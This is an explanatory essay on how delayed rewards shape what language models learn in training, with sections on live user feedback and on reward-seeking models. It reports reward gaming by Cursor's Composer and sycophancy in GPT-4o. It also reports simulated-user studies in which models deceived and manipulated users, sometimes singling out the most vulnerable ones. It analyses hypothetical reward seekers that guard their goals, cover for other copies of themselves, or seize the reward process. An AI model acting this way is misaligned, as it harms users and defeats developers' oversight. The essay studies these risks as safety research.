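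The correction is right on average, but a few attempts with very large weights can dominate a single update. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the text, which makes the plain method impractical. Long agent transcripts are especially difficult because, according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), their weights can span several orders of magnitude.

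Developers therefore use approximations, such as weighting each token by its own ratio and ignoring the rest of the product. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that this makes the gradient biased. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* describes the same method as an accurate estimate for a different objective. An update towards that objective is guaranteed to improve only on the version that produced the data, so the new model can be worse than the one it replaces. If grades take a week to arrive, the update is guaranteed to improve only on last week's model.

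*LlamaRL* (2025) also caps each token's ratio. Raising the cap reduces bias but increases variance. Another method takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps the weight near 1 for texts of any length. But *VESPO* shows that this hides real differences between texts. If every token has a ratio of 0.99, a text of 50 tokens should get a weight of about 0.6 and a text of 500 tokens about 0.007, yet both get 0.99.

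Developers can also prevent most of the drift. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes how the mismatch builds up over the updates between deliveries of new weights. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits it by delivering new weights often and slowing the production of attempts when too many are waiting for training. This works when the lag comes from the training system itself, but it doesn't help much when the attempt is finished and the developers are waiting to see whether a patch survives the week. They would have to update the model less often during that week or accept the drift.

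Developers also have to save the original token probabilities with each transcript. *FlashREINFORCE* warns that recomputing them later may give different numbers, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. Even with perfect records, the ratio corrects for changes in the model but not in its environment. For example, if the engineers have since adopted a tool that makes entangled patches easy to remove, last week's survival rates no longer predict whether a new patch will survive.

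### Noise and hindsight

The longer developers wait, the more other causes affect the result. In the example, with about 60 patches of each kind, the difference between survival rates of 0.85 and 0.70 equals two standard errors. If an unrelated reorganization of the project deletes half of all patches before day seven, the survival rates fall to 0.425 and 0.35, and it takes about 340 patches of each kind for the difference to equal two standard errors. The grade is still correct on average, but the developers need more than five times as much data.

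Hindsight credit assignment is a method for finding the actions that mattered among many that didn't. It trains a second model to look at a later reward and estimate which action the agent probably took. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, estimate the value of taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ · (h(a | s, Rₜ₊ₖ) / π(a | s)) · Rₜ₊ₖ ]

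Here h is the probability of the action given the later reward, and π is its ordinary probability under the policy. If the reward is independent of the action, h equals π and the ratio h/π is 1 for every action, so no action gets more credit than another. If an action is more common than usual when the reward is high, its ratio for high rewards is above 1 and it gets more credit.

The method recovers the survival rate of each kind of patch. If the model chooses each kind half the time, 54.8 percent of surviving patches are entangled, so the ratio is 0.548 / 0.5, or about 1.10. Multiplying by the overall survival rate of 0.775 gives 0.85 for entangled patches. The same calculation gives 0.70 for clean patches. Because entangled patches score higher, better credit assignment would make the model learn to entangle its code faster. It improves the estimate of the reward without changing what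 the reward measures.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks. One resembles deciding in the morning whether to take an umbrella. Only the first of about 50 actions matters, and it changes the final reward by 0.04. The steps in between give random rewards whose sum has a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than 17 times the first action's effect. Their version of the method learned the right first action faster than ordinary actor-critic training, which relies on a learned estimate of future reward and gives more credit to actions close to the outcome. It also learned faster than an earlier hindsight method that did not filter the noise in immediate rewards.

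In a second task, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps. When it froze after four of the 39 steps and the rewards in between were very noisy, actor-critic training failed almost completely, while the hindsight method did well. With less noise, actor-critic training was the best method for nearly every freezing time. It was also far better at landing a simulated spacecraft, where rewards are frequent and informative. The hindsight method is therefore useful mainly when the delay is long and the rewards are very noisy.

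Grades that arrive after a week often have both features, but they also come with old data, which the method handles poorly. The probability h depends on the current policy, so developers have to retrain the hindsight model as the policy changes, usually on only the latest data. The experiments involved delays of a few dozen steps within an episode, so they don't show whether the method would work for a language model that has changed several times before the grade arrives.

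### Early signs of late outcomes

Advertising and recommendation systems face the same difficulty. An advertiser wants purchases, which may come days after a click, and a news service may want its readers to renew their subscriptions next year. Developers can avoid the wait by rewarding an early sign of the result, such as a visit to the checkout page or a finished article. This shortens the horizon to the moment the system records that sign. It also changes the incentive, since a misleading headline may get more people to finish an article but make them less likely to renew.

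Another approach is to count only the late results that have already arrived, but this favours actions that work quickly. Suppose two advertisements, one for socks and one for sofas, each lead to a purchase after 10 percent of clicks. Within a day, 90 percent of the sock purchases have arrived but only 30 percent of the sofa purchases. If the developers grade after one day and treat every missing purchase as a failure, socks score 9 percent and sofas 3 percent. Dividing each score by the share of purchases that normally arrive within a day restores the 10 percent for both. But the developers can learn those shares only from earlier advertisements whose results they waited for, so the corrected grade is partly a forecast.

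### Grading a forecast instead of a result

A *reward model* makes the forecast explicit. Developers train it on past actions and their delayed results, then use it to score each new action immediately. In the patch example, a well-trained reward model would give every entangled patch 0.85 and every clean patch 0.70. On average, the resulting updates would favour entanglement exactly as strongly as updates based on grades given after a week. They would also be less noisy, because each patch would receive its expected result rather than a 1 or a 0.

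Yet nothing that happens after the attempt can affect its update. If engineers remove an entangled patch on Tuesday, the model has already received 0.85 for it. Grading by forecast and grading by result also reward different things when the model tries something new. If the model finds a way to make patches hard to remove that isn't in the past data, a grade based on survival will start to reinforce it after the first week, but the reward model may not detect it. Conversely, the reward model would give 0.85 to a patch that only looks entangled, even though engineers could remove it easily.

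The engineers' removal of the patch on Tuesday can still influence training if the developers add the removal to the reward model's data. The reward model then scores later patches differently, which is a form of cross-episode coupling, but the removed patch itself gets no credit or blame. If the developers also rescore their old transcripts with the improved reward model and train on them again, they are revising rewards, and the removal then affects the training update for the removed patch too.

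Carlsmith leaves predicted consequences out of the incentivized episode for partly philosophical reasons. Suppose a model acts at time 1, a supervisor predicts at time 2 how many gold coins will result at time 5, and the update follows at time 3. If the prediction is perfect, the update is the same as one that waited for the coins. Carlsmith counts only ordinary causes, so the episode does not extend to time 5 when the update relies on a prediction. Saying that it did, though tempting because the two updates match, would imply that information had in effect travelled back in time. The choice also has a practical basis, since a thief who took the coins at time 4 would change an update that waited for them but not the one made at time 3.

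Carlsmith expects developers to need forecasts as tasks get longer. A company that wants a model to maximize its profit over the next year cannot run many rounds of training in which it waits a year before each update. It can instead look at real results for as long as waiting remains practical, and forecast the rest. (Training based on human approval uses a similar idea in order to limit what a model learns to plan for.)

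If this works as intended, the model can look beyond the end of the episode. How far ahead it looks depends mainly on which future results the evaluators consider when they score its actions. Training might also fail in a simpler way, by producing a model that aims to impress the evaluators.

Carlsmith adds that forecasts are likely to be less precise than results, which makes it harder to control which long-term goal the model acquires. An evaluator may be able to predict that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also seriously harm other people. A grade given after three years could account for that harm. A grade given today might be the same for a model that wants the company to succeed without harming anyone and one that wants profit regardless of who is harmed.

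## What does training on feedback from real users reward?

People who use a released model grade its work all the time, often without meaning to. They keep or delete its edits, thank it, or repeat a request. Developers who turn these reactions into rewards don't have to simulate a user or pay a grader. But most reactions come within minutes, while a model's influence on its users can last for months.

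### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' behaviour. Developers mostly train such models in simulated environments. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is much harder, so Cursor also trains on real sessions.

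Each cycle starts with a checkpoint that users are already working with. Cursor's software records how they respond, over billions of tokens of interaction, and converts the record into rewards. Cursor then updates the weights, tests the new version for serious declines, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained, which avoids most of the problems with transcripts from older versions. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

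Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and they are hard to interpret further because Jackson and colleagues don't report the underlying rates or how long an edit had to stay to be counted.

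At that time Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the incentivized horizon was about an hour, not five. If a user found a bug the next morning, it was too late to affect the update for that edit. The user's complaint might count against the wrong reply if the software attached it to Composer's most recent one.

Jackson and colleagues expected the delay to grow. Agents that work in the background might return to the user only every few hours, and the user would then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor was adapting its training to this rarer but clearer feedback. There is no public sign that it has finished. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes reinforcement learning on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* also describe training on constructed tasks. None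 of the three mentions a longer loop with live users. (The later models are called Grok because Cursor built them with SpaceX's AI unit. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.)

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a longer run of reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours. That lengthens the horizon within a task but doesn't require feedback from users. Grok 4.5 did learn from users in another way, by training on trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how developers and agents work together. A model that learns from such records can be influenced by earlier models' actions without any reward passing back to those actions.

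### How Composer avoided bad scores

Training on live feedback led Composer to exploit its reward in at least two ways. One involved tool calls, which Composer uses to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for one, and it learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail.

Discarding data can have the same effect as rewarding it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the baseline is the average over all requests, 0.6. On a hard request, a valid call leads to success only 20 percent of the time, so its average weight in the update is −0.4. Cursor initially discarded broken calls, so they have no weight. The updates make valid calls less likely on hard requests, and because the probabilities of all possible calls add up to 1, broken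 calls become more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then get −0.6, which is worse than the valid call's average of −0.4.

The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of editing would have kept falling steeply, but Cursor noticed the

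problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

In both exploits, the reward came from the same interaction, so neither is evidence that Composer had learned to plan for later interactions. A slightly longer horizon might even have helped with the questions. If a question's credit had included the score of the edit that followed the user's answer, a question that improved the edit would have earned more, and a needless one would have gained nothing.

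Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with when real people depend on its work. Cheating on a simulated task just raises the score, but real users complain, so each attempted exploit becomes a bug report. This argument is persuasive when the exploit annoys people or changes something easy to measure, such as the rate of editing. It is much less persuasive for behaviour that people enjoy at the time and regret later, because they would praise it in their feedback.

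### Three effects of one reply

A reply can affect the current user's response, the same user's later conversations, and the mix of users and tasks that supply the next round of training data. A reward computed separately for each interaction credits the reply only for its effect on the current user's response. The other two effects change who starts the next conversation and in what frame of mind, so they belong to the starting-state term of the gradient, which per-episode updates leave out.

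Suppose a model can reply with flattery or candour, and each user has one conversation a week. Of the users who receive flattery, 80 percent approve of the reply, but only 50 percent return the following week. Of those who receive candid replies, 70 percent approve and 60 percent return. If each approval earns one point, training reinforces flattery, and whether users return has no effect on the result.

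Now suppose the developers wait a week and add a bonus B if the user has returned. The expected rewards are

flattery: 0.8 + 0.5·B

candour: 0.7 + 0.6·B

so candour earns more only if B is above 1, which means a return has to be worth more than an approval. The developers could instead credit each reply with all of the user's later approvals. If the model always behaves the same way, a flattered user has 2 conversations on average and approves of 1.6 replies, while a candidly treated user has 2.5 and approves of 1.75. With a cross-episode discount of w, candour wins if w is above about 0.77.

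Rewarding a model when users come back extends the horizon to a week or more, but it doesn't guarantee better behaviour, because what the model learns depends on why people return. A coding model could earn the reward by leaving a small fault in each repair, so that the user has to come back. A user might also return out of habit, or because an employer pays for only one product.

The effect on the mix of users is harder to credit to any single reply, since it may involve people who never saw that reply. A satisfied programmer, for example, might recommend the product to colleagues who bring different tasks. Developers can more easily capture this effect by comparing whole checkpoints, each with its own group of users over several weeks, but the result depends heavily on what they measure. Suppose that 80 of a checkpoint's 100 users approve of 90 percent of its replies and the other 20, who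 are hard to please, approve of 40 percent. The average is 80 percent. If the 20 leave, the average rises to 90 percent, but the number of approvals falls from 80 to 72 for every 100 replies that the original users would have received. Selecting by the average, unlike selecting by total approvals, would therefore favour a checkpoint that drove the difficult users away, much as selecting on accuracy did in the news-recommendation simulation.

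| Effect of a reply | Does a reward for each interaction credit it? | What would credit it |
|---|---|---|
| The current user's response | Yes | Nothing further |
| The same user's later conversations | No | A bonus for returning, or a share of the reward from later conversations |
| Which users and tasks supply the next data | No | Selection among checkpoints by their results with separate groups of users, over a long enough time |

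Cursor's test suites can't give a model credit or blame for whether users later leave, because the tests are fixed and users leaving doesn't affect the results. Its A/B tests might, if each group of users kept one version for weeks, but that is difficult when Cursor releases a new version every five hours.

### Retraining on data the model has shaped

A model's effects on its users change its training data, so they influence training even when no reward is attributed to them. Researchers call this *performative prediction* when a model's predictions affect the outcomes it is trying to predict, such as an election forecast that changes who turns out to vote (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, 2026). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

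As in performative reinforcement learning, repeated retraining can settle at a *stable point* instead of the *optimal point*. A model at a stable point is best only for the data that its own release produces. A small calculation shows how far apart the two points can be.

Let x be the amount of flattery in a reply, from 0 to 1, and h the amount that users have become used to. Suppose they rate a reply, out of 100, at

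100 − 200·(x − 0.2 − 0.5·h)² − 30·h

The squared term means users like a reply best when its flattery is 0.2 + 0.5·h, so they want more flattery as they get used to it. The last term lowers every rating as the habit grows, perhaps because people who have heard too much praise make worse decisions and are less happy with the results.

The developers start with no flattery and retrain after users have adjusted to each release. They take h as given, so the last term doesn't affect their choice of x. Successive retrainings set x at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, approaching 0.4. At 0.4, users rate the replies at 88, and no other amount of flattery would get a higher rating from users with that habit.

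The optimal amount of flattery is 0.1, which gets a rating of 92.5. Retraining moves the model away from this amount even if the developers start there. Users who are used to 0.1 would rate a reply with 0.25 at 97, so more flattery appears to improve the rating by 4.5 points. Once users have adjusted to 0.25, the rating falls to about 91, below the original 92.5. Replies with even more flattery would then get higher ratings again.

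Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Weakly enough means ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ how steeply the bowl curves and β how quickly the loss's slope can change. They also showed that, under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are close together when ε is small. In the example, one more unit of flattery raises the amount users want by half a unit, so each round halves the distance to 0.4. If it raised that amount by more than one unit, each round would move the model further from the stable point. The loss of a large language model isn't bowl-shaped, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for systems like Composer, but their training also ignores the model's influence on the data.

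The speed of retraining also matters. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change a model in days, while people's skills and institutions' rules take weeks, months or years to change. A model retrained every few hours can fit its users' current habits almost immediately and then follow those habits as they drift. Comparing any two consecutive versions would reveal little of the damage, because most of the drift comes from earlier versions.

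The data can also become less informative. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system that learns from radiologists' confirmations of its suggestions. Junior doctors learn to read scans with its annotations, and senior ones lose practice, so both become less likely to catch its errors. Doctors could then agree with the system more often while diagnoses got worse.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

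In April 2025, OpenAI had a widely noticed failure with training on user ratings. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

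The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Several changes, including ones to the use of memory and the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that combining them might have made the model more sycophantic.

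The tests before release had not revealed the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the results of automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. A model trained to produce replies that people like will tend to do well on a test of whether people like its replies.

A thumbs-up usually comes within minutes of a reply, so this reward covers the reply's effects up to the end of the conversation at most. It covers even less if a reward model trained on old ratings scores the new replies. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

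Researchers had already seen worse behaviour in simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. The models talked with these users about personal problems in one setting and helped them book travel in another. They reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this raised the ratings. For example, a model would encourage a user's drug habit, or claim that it had booked a trip when the booking system had failed.

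These rewards also covered only the conversation. A simulated traveller who believed the booking had worked gave a good rating, and the simulation ended before the traveller could discover at the airport that there was no ticket. A rating given after the trip would have penalised the model for the lie, so in this case a longer horizon would have discouraged deception.

Williams and colleagues also varied how many users were open to manipulation. When only 2 percent were, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with almost everyone else. Once a model could tell these users apart, it could behave well with the other 98 percent and still get the extra ratings from manipulating the 2 percent. An average over all users would hardly have revealed the problem. The researchers tried mixing in safety training and using another language model to filter the data. Both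 helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, and the simulated users may have been easier to fool than real people. But the GPT-4o episode a few months later showed the same general tendency with real ratings, though OpenAI's account doesn't describe the model doing anything like targeting particular users.

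### Learning from experience without a score

Some systems learn from deployment without turning the experience into numbers. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, proposed a loop in two stages. First, the model reads the records of its own interactions one after another and writes down lessons that might apply elsewhere. Then training transfers the lessons into the weights, so that later the model can act on them without having them in its context. (An agent with a memory store and frozen weights stops after the first stage.)

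The transfer uses two copies of the model. The teacher is frozen and has the lessons e in its context. The student sees only the interaction so far, x, and writes a reply y. Training adjusts the student to reduce

average over t of D( π(· | x, earlier tokens of y) ‖ π₀(· | e, x, earlier tokens of y) )

where π is the student, π₀ the teacher, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student therefore learns to reply as the teacher would with the lessons in view. Composer 2.5's training includes a similar step, in which Cursor inserts a hint at the point where the model made a mistake and trains the model to act as if it had seen the hint. Cursor uses it alongside ordinary rewards.

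Dong and colleagues tested their loop on two text games, Frozen Lake and a version of Sokoban, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to discover the rules by playing. Each game lasted up to five turns, and after each turn the model read a description of the result, such as having fallen into a hole. The models extracted lessons from 15 to 50 games at a time, and training then used 1,280 or 6,400 games per round. The share of games won on 128 new maps rose over successive rounds. On Frozen Lake, the smallest model's replies shrank to about 70 percent of their original length by the third round.

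The incentivized horizon is unusual here because the student's new reply never runs in the game, so it has no consequences that could change its own update. Yet the lessons may draw on events many turns after a decision, because the model that writes them reads complete games. A fall at turn five can produce a lesson that changes what the student does at turn one. In the main version of the method, that lesson comes from different games from those the student practises on, so earlier actions affect training without receiving credit. If the records covered a customer's dealings with a company over several months, the lessons could cover those months too, and might include advice to keep customers coming back. How far ahead the lessons look would then depend on what the records contain and on what the model that writes the lessons treats as success. Dong and colleagues tested only games, where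 success is clear from the text.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that suggests code to real programmers at the cursor. The system then follows the file until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, and treats the code left at that position as the right answer. Another language model shortens this code to a suggestion the programmer could check within seconds, and training teaches the original model to produce the shortened version. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent.

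The model trains on the code as it stands when the programmer leaves that spot, perhaps minutes after the suggestion. Dong, Liang and colleagues trust this code because programmers are responsible for the result and will correct a bad suggestion. But if a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion without noticing, the model is then trained on its own mistake. Acceptance could then rise partly because programmers have got used to the model's style. The researchers found that the gains carried over to users outside Tencent, which is some evidence that the model didn't learn only the habits of the company's own staff.

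### When learning from users makes a model worse

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested such a loop for much longer than a few rounds. Small language models worked by day on 30 tasks and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted up to a year, and all the users were simulated. Most runs used a model with 0.6 billion parameters on WebShop, the simulated online shop, with regular tests on 50 tasks outside the training set. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the untrained model scored about 13.

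When the model was trained on the true result of each purchase, it reached 62 within a week and stayed near there. When it was trained on its own judgments of its work, it rose to 55 by day 7 and then fell to 27 by day 14. Giving it the user's words as well didn't help. After a year, five models that judged themselves with access to those words averaged 5, with three of them at 0, while one trained on true results ended at 61.

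Kongsilp then built a separate judge with frozen weights, which was given the user's reaction but not the result. With users who reacted plainly, models trained on its verdicts averaged about 40 on day 14. When the users were more realistic, some thanked the model warmly for trying but left without buying anything, and a second version of the judge counted this as approval. Three of five models fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, having trained on one to three such failures. The other two reached 55 and 57.

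A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread only 1.0 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8 percent, and four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10 percent of their lessons came from failed attempts. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models trained on true results. Kongsilp left the cause of the decline open, since other models had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons.

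Models with a larger share of failures among their lessons over the first 14 days tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only its failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 models trained on the separate judges' verdicts in the shop, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

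The collapse is an extreme case of a model shaping its own data. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. Untrained models bought something in 19 percent of test tasks, models trained on true results in 99 percent, and collapsed models in 4 percent. A model that has stopped buying produces no successful attempts for a judge to accept, so later training has little to correct it with. One collapsed model stayed at 0 for all 60 days while it kept retraining on its early bad lessons.

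Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help when the users don't know what happened. Kongsilp also tested models as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company, where the customer couldn't see the company's database. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for bookings it had failed to change, and 80 percent of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. After 30 days, the share of test tasks that models with 1.7 billion parameters completed had fallen from 23 to 4 percent. For models trained on the true results, it fell to 13 percent. Those models improved at the airline tasks, which made up most of their training, but got worse at the phone company's tasks, which they were never trained on.

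The comparison between judges has limits. Models with any judge other than the true result also got a second try at failed shopping tasks and trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts, so the judge wasn't the only difference. The largest model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one might judge its own work better, but it would have the same difficulty with a customer who thanks it for a booking that doesn't exist.

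In all these runs, the reward or lesson depended on what was known by the end of the attempt or its retry. Kongsilp suggests learning instead from what people do afterwards, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. Users' politeness wouldn't hide failures in this evidence, which could include outcomes they couldn't see at first. Training could also take account of consequences over days or weeks rather than minutes. In a system that trains every night, a cancellation would often arrive after the model had learned from the conversation, so developers would have to revise the lesson or delay it, as with any late grade.

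## Does a longer horizon in training make a model care about reward beyond its episode?

If developers grade a model's patch after a week, training rewards the model for how the patch performs during that week. A model trained this way might come to care about tidy code, what engineers think of it, the grade, or several things that are hard to summarize. Any of these concerns could extend beyond the week.

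If a model comes to care about reward, it matters which reward it cares about. An *on-episode reward seeker* aims only at the reward that will reinforce its current actions. A *beyond-episode reward seeker* also aims at reward in other episodes, such as those of every copy with the same weights. When they repair a program on Monday, both want Monday's tests to pass, but only the beyond-episode seeker has a reason to leave a hint for the copy that works on Tuesday.

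The difference affects how easily developers can catch such a model. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside a sealed container. An on-episode seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to release it. A beyond-episode seeker that expects more reward from being released has a reason to decline. When monitoring another copy of itself, an on-episode seeker gains nothing by covering up misbehaviour, but a beyond-episode seeker might do so to protect that copy's reward.

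### What a month-long episode adds

Carlsmith considers a model trained on month-long episodes, where each update depends on an action's consequences over that month. Even a model that seeks reward only within its episode becomes more dangerous in this case, because it would gain from seizing the reward process if it could do so within the month.

Carlsmith also thinks that long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. The most concrete reason is that pursuing a goal in the distant future requires noticing distant consequences, predicting them and planning around them. Training on month-long episodes would build these skills, so the model would be better equipped to pursue a long-term goal if one appeared. More speculatively, such a model might spend more time thinking about the distant future, and its goals could attach to what it thinks about. Carlsmith also has a vaguer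 intuition that a model trained to look a month ahead is more likely than one trained to look five minutes ahead to end up with goals that have no time limit, but doesn't see how to justify it. An appeal to simplicity doesn't obviously help, since "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler idea than "a month".

However, a month is still very different from the indefinite future. Training penalizes a model that openly gives up reward within the horizon for something later, and Carlsmith notes that this is true whether episodes last five minutes or a year. Training on episodes of either length puts no direct pressure on a model to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

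The argument applies to any horizon length, but the penalty may come up less often when the horizon is long. For example, a model with no time limit on its goals might make small sacrifices whenever they will eventually bring a larger benefit. If the delays before the benefit follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten days, an incentivized horizon of one day means that the updates reflect the sacrifice but not the benefit in e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, of cases. With a horizon of 30 days, the share is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. In this example, the longer horizon removes most of the pressure against unlimited goals, though it adds no pressure towards them. It would make almost no difference to a model whose sacrifices bring benefits only after decades.

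Carlsmith's comparison also assumes that every model already has goals and understands its situation. Training on long tasks might give a model both, so the comparison could understate the effect of that training.

Grades based on forecasts of an action's later effects can also teach a model to care about the distant future, however short its episodes are. Carlsmith compares this to working for a perceptive supervisor who is hard to manipulate. An employee who tries to make the company profitable may do as well in reviews as one who studies the supervisor, and wastes less effort.

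### Which copies does a model count as itself?

Two AI safety researchers set out the case for each kind of reward seeker in March 2026. Their arguments depend mainly on what a model regards as part of itself, and on whether training penalizes it for helping the other parts. The researchers say little about the length of episodes.

Before reinforcement learning begins, a model has read a lot of text that refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Developers may strengthen this impression by training a consistent character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, is meant to give the model a stable identity, based on rules that apply to all its copies. If the model then discovers during reinforcement learning that it can pursue reward, it may pursue reward for everything that shares its weights.

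Reinforcement learning can narrow this idea of the self. When episodes affect one another but have separate rewards, as with shared code or confessions, a model scores lower if it gives up some of its own reward to help other copies. Even without this interaction, thinking about other episodes uses time and tokens without helping with the current task. A model that seeks reward beyond its episode may also make mistakes that lower its score, such as wrongly deciding that training is over, or avoiding a high-reward exploit because developers might notice it.

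The researchers expect the change from one motive to the other to be fairly easy. Both kinds of model want reward and differ only in whose reward they want, so a small update to the model's idea of itself might be enough. A model that wanted to make paperclips, by contrast, would need a new goal.

A beyond-episode seeker could resist the change by *goal-guarding*, which means behaving as training demands so that training doesn't change its goal. It would refuse to help another copy now so that it keeps its goal and can help other copies later. This takes planning and self-restraint. It is harder for reward seekers than for a paperclip maximizer, which cannot make many paperclips during training and so has little reason to take risks. A beyond-episode reward seeker can often raise another copy's reward just by keeping quiet, and each time it lowers its own reward to do so, training could change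 its goal. Some beyond-episode seekers might also care only about the next few days, and so would have no reason to protect their goals for the longer term.

Several considerations favour the beyond-episode seeker. If developers isolate episodes well, it never gets a chance to help another copy, so wanting to never lowers its reward. It also already has some of the knowledge that goal-guarding requires, because any reward seeker has to understand how developers grade it. And it has a reason to behave well in developers' tests, since it wants its copies to be released. Suppose training produced equal numbers of on-episode seekers and goal-guarding beyond-episode seekers, and tests caught half of the on-episode seekers but only a tenth of the goal-guarding ones. The goal-guarding models would then make up 64 percent of those that passed.

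After release, a model that seeks reward only in its current episode can also drift towards caring about other episodes, because the two motives are similar. A slight drift hardly changes what the model does in the current episode, so it has little reason to resist. Notes passed between copies of the model could push the drift further.

The table gives the researchers' estimates for near-future models and how each type would behave if it could help another copy by giving up some of its own reward.

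| Type of reward seeker | Behaviour in training | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| On-episode | Doesn't help, because it doesn't care about the other copy | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | Doesn't help, in order to protect its goal | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | Helps, and loses reward | 20% |

These figures are tentative judgements, and they apply only to models that seek reward. If 30 percent of near-future models were reward seekers, the overall chance that a near-future model seeks reward beyond its episode would be 0.3 × 0.45, or 13.5 percent.

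The researchers lean towards on-episode seekers because they doubt that near-future models will be good at goal-guarding, think a model's idea of itself is easy to change, and expect at least some interaction between training episodes. They also mention that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identified with that conversation. The doubt about goal-guarding seems the least likely of these reasons to last, because models that understand their training better should be better at protecting their goals from it.

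The way training assigns credit can push a model towards a narrower or broader idea of itself. Per-episode credit favours a narrow one, because it discourages the model from giving up reward now to help later copies of itself. Credit across episodes, as in LaMer's sequences of three attempts, rewards such sacrifices. A model that wants all three attempts to succeed is still an on-episode seeker, because all three rewards reinforce its first actions. But it has practised working for the benefit of later attempts, and it might extend that habit to attempts whose rewards never reinforce its actions. Whether it would depends on how the model generalizes, which can't be determined from the training formula.

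### How long does the model think its episode is?

Seizing power to get reward takes many actions, so the risk from an on-episode seeker depends on how long it believes its episode is when it has dangerous access. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) contrasts a model told to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with many models that each have a small research task and a small budget. If each of these models cares only about its own task, it has less to gain from drastic action.

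In ordinary use there may be no reward, which leaves it unclear what a reward seeker would do. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of reward seeker. The first becomes less interested in reward as it grows more confident that nobody is training it, and its other motives take over. The second acts as though it were in training, however strong the evidence against this, and tries to imagine the most likely way that could be true. Training favors the second kind somewhat, because a model that slacks off whenever it thinks nobody is grading it will sometimes be graded anyway. The advantage may be small if nothing in training looks as convincingly real as actual use.

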